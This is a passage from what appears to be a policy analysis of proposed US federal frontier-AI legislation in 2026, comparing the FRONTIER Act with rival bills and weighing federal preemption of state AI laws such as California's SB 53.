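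### The rival bills

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Narrow bills have had more success. In January, for example, the Senate passed one that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). The main alternatives to the FRONTIER Act would regulate developers in very different ways.

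| Proposal | Main duty | Federal body | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Safety framework, outside checks, disclosure and incident reports, depending on size | Commerce | Emergency order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing before release | Energy | Release is illegal if the developer doesn't take part |
| Blackburn draft | Take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | FTC | None from the duty of care itself |
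| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Do not build superintelligence or its listed precursors | New department | Outright ban |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and long experience with nuclear weapons secrets. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and hand over materials such as the model's weights on request. A developer that released the model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

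That bill would let the government examine a model before its release, which the FRONTIER Act would not. But the developer would only have to take part in the tests, so the bill would not by itself keep a model that did badly off the market. The program is meant partly to help Congress design permanent rules. The two bills could work well together, since this one would provide the tests and the FRONTIER Act would provide the power to act on a bad result.

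Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's safety duties, this could help the woman who had a stroke after following a chatbot's advice, because it would cover even a single foreseeable injury. But it may do little for people who don't use the developer's products, such as the victims of an engineered disease, and what counts as reasonable might stay unclear until courts had decided several cases.

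A September bill in the Senate would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties. The FTC is suited to that role because it has long experience with misleading claims, but it would need new expertise to judge whether a model was dangerous. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would add a mandatory requirement to a federal approach that has relied mostly on voluntary ones.

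Another September bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the traits the bill forbids as precursors to superintelligence would cover existing systems. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

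### Trump's order against state laws

The dispute over state power predates all of these bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defense bill, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Trump responded that December with Executive Order 14365 (Leicht, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*).

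The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws the department considered too burdensome, and sought to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Members of both parties objected, including California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, according to FGS Global.

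An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and no federal statute yet covers what SB 53 covers. One argument the order suggests is that states are unlawfully regulating interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. A law requiring companies that do business in California to publish safety documents looks no more vulnerable to that argument.

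In practice, the order may make states more cautious, since a lawsuit or lost funding costs a state money even if it eventually wins. New York and Illinois still completed their frontier laws in 2026.

### The three-year freeze

The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

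Two California laws show what the freeze would have meant. AB 2013 is the training-data law that xAI has challenged in court. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) objected that the law applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. SB 942 requires large providers to watermark images, audio and video that their AI creates. The draft would have overridden that part of the law and had NIST, the federal standards institute, write voluntary standards instead.

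DLA Piper thought the freeze could override the three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. Given this disagreement, companies and states would probably end up asking the courts to decide.

### The July clause

The July text would override state law on fewer subjects than the draft, but with no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, but only where these concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, set rules for the AI they buy and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

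The sponsors clearly mean the clause to cover laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names as examples. The word "new" makes the legal effect less certain. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they took effect before the federal act. A developer could reply that Congress would not have forbidden states to "enforce" such laws if it meant to leave existing ones alone. Judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a press office's summary, so the sponsors should name the laws they mean in the bill.

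The timing creates a worse problem, because the clause has no delayed start and would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If the clause covers existing laws, there would be no enforceable duty to publish a framework for up to a year, and no working duty to report incidents such as the theft of a model for up to six months.

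The clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the bill's duties apply only to frontier developers. A state could not require reports about catastrophic incidents involving a smaller model, even though no federal law would require them either. It also could not require the laboratory with $3 billion in spending and $40 million in revenue to publish a safety framework.

The clause might do less to stop harsher state laws than milder ones, because it lists disclosure, audits and reporting, but not rules that ban the release of a dangerous model or require a particular safeguard. A company could argue, perhaps successfully, that such a rule conflicts with the federal system as a whole, but the clause itself would not settle the matter. California's whistleblower protections would also probably survive, because they concern what employees may report rather than what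 the developer must disclose.

LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* warns that experts rarely agree on what the exception for general laws covers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seems safe from preemption because it relies mainly on such laws. The outcome is less clear if a state amended its data breach law to mention stolen model weights, because the law as a whole would apply to every business but the amendment would matter mainly to AI developers.

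In return, state attorneys general could help enforce the federal act. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision, so a small federal settlement might end a stronger state case.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". That is not a strong reason to override the three existing state frontier laws, because they are so similar, but more states may pass their own. If ten states each required a different safety test, a developer's best testers might spend their time running those tests instead of looking for new dangers.

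Who gets to decide also matters, because a catastrophe would cross state borders and only Congress answers to voters in every state it could affect. Federal officials could check a company's reports against intelligence that the states lack.

Accepting preemption could also help a strict federal bill pass. Obernolte wanted a preemptive bill from the beginning, and some Republicans may support strict federal duties only if the bill also limits the states. Even the July text is tougher than state law on stolen model weights and penalties, and it would let the government suspend a model. If the realistic choice is between that bill and no federal law, giving up some state power could leave the public safer.

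### The case for keeping state power

States passed frontier laws while Congress was still debating drafts. They may need to act first again, because Congress often takes years to amend a technology law, and the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold in the meantime. A federal ceiling would prevent states from filling gaps they noticed. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

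A national rule also depends on one administration being willing to enforce it. The Under Secretary would answer to the Commerce secretary, who answers to the president. If all three lost interest in enforcing the federal act, state attorneys general could sue under it, but they could not change its rules or make Commerce investigate. ARI considers the FRONTIER Act better than the June draft but still objects to preemption.

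Mortgage lending shows what can happen when federal law removes a state protection and puts too little in its place. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from many state laws against predatory mortgage lending. Lei Ding and colleagues later found that some of those banks' mortgages became riskier than comparable loans from lenders that still had to follow the state rules. The comparison with AI is limited because the federal mortgage rules were weaker than the best state laws, while the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than SB 53 in important respects.

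Trahan's November revision favors the states by making the federal act a minimum that they can exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. It would immediately raise the standard in the 47 states without a frontier law. But it would not prevent a patchwork of state rules, because any state could still add its own test or audit. It also leaves out much of what Obernolte set out to achieve, so Republican votes may be harder to win.

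A narrower form of preemption might satisfy more people. Congress could override a state duty only for developers that have an equivalent federal duty, and only once the federal duty is in force. A company would then file one set of reports, and no developer would lose a state duty before a federal one replaced it. States could still regulate smaller developers and dangers that Congress had not foreseen. Congress could also make the override expire after five years, so that lawmakers would have to review the law to keep the override in place.

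### After the November elections

The bill had influential supporters in the fall but had made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed six sponsors in early September and no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. Kelley reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was hoping for a committee vote that month. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

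On September 9 OpenAI contacted congressional offices to urge them to pass a law, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and said the company would also support some state laws. A week later, Representatives Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately, according to a release from Trahan's office (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but did not expect a quick result.

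Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. That seems right, because a Democratic majority is more likely to accept a federal minimum, which states could exceed, than a ceiling. The November version of the bill is therefore more likely to pass the new House than the July version.

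Democrats cannot pass a bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who signed an order against state laws a year ago, could veto one that left them in place. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The most likely deal is therefore limited preemption of state law in exchange for firm federal duties, which is roughly where Obernolte and Trahan began.

Leicht argued before the elections that the best chance for an AI law would come right after them, before the next primaries make compromise harder. On that view, the sponsors have until about the end of 2027 to reach a compromise.

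From January, the new majority's Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and call officials to testify without needing the president's signature. They could demand the federal testing framework that the White House has refused to publish, and an account of which models the government has held back and on what legal authority.
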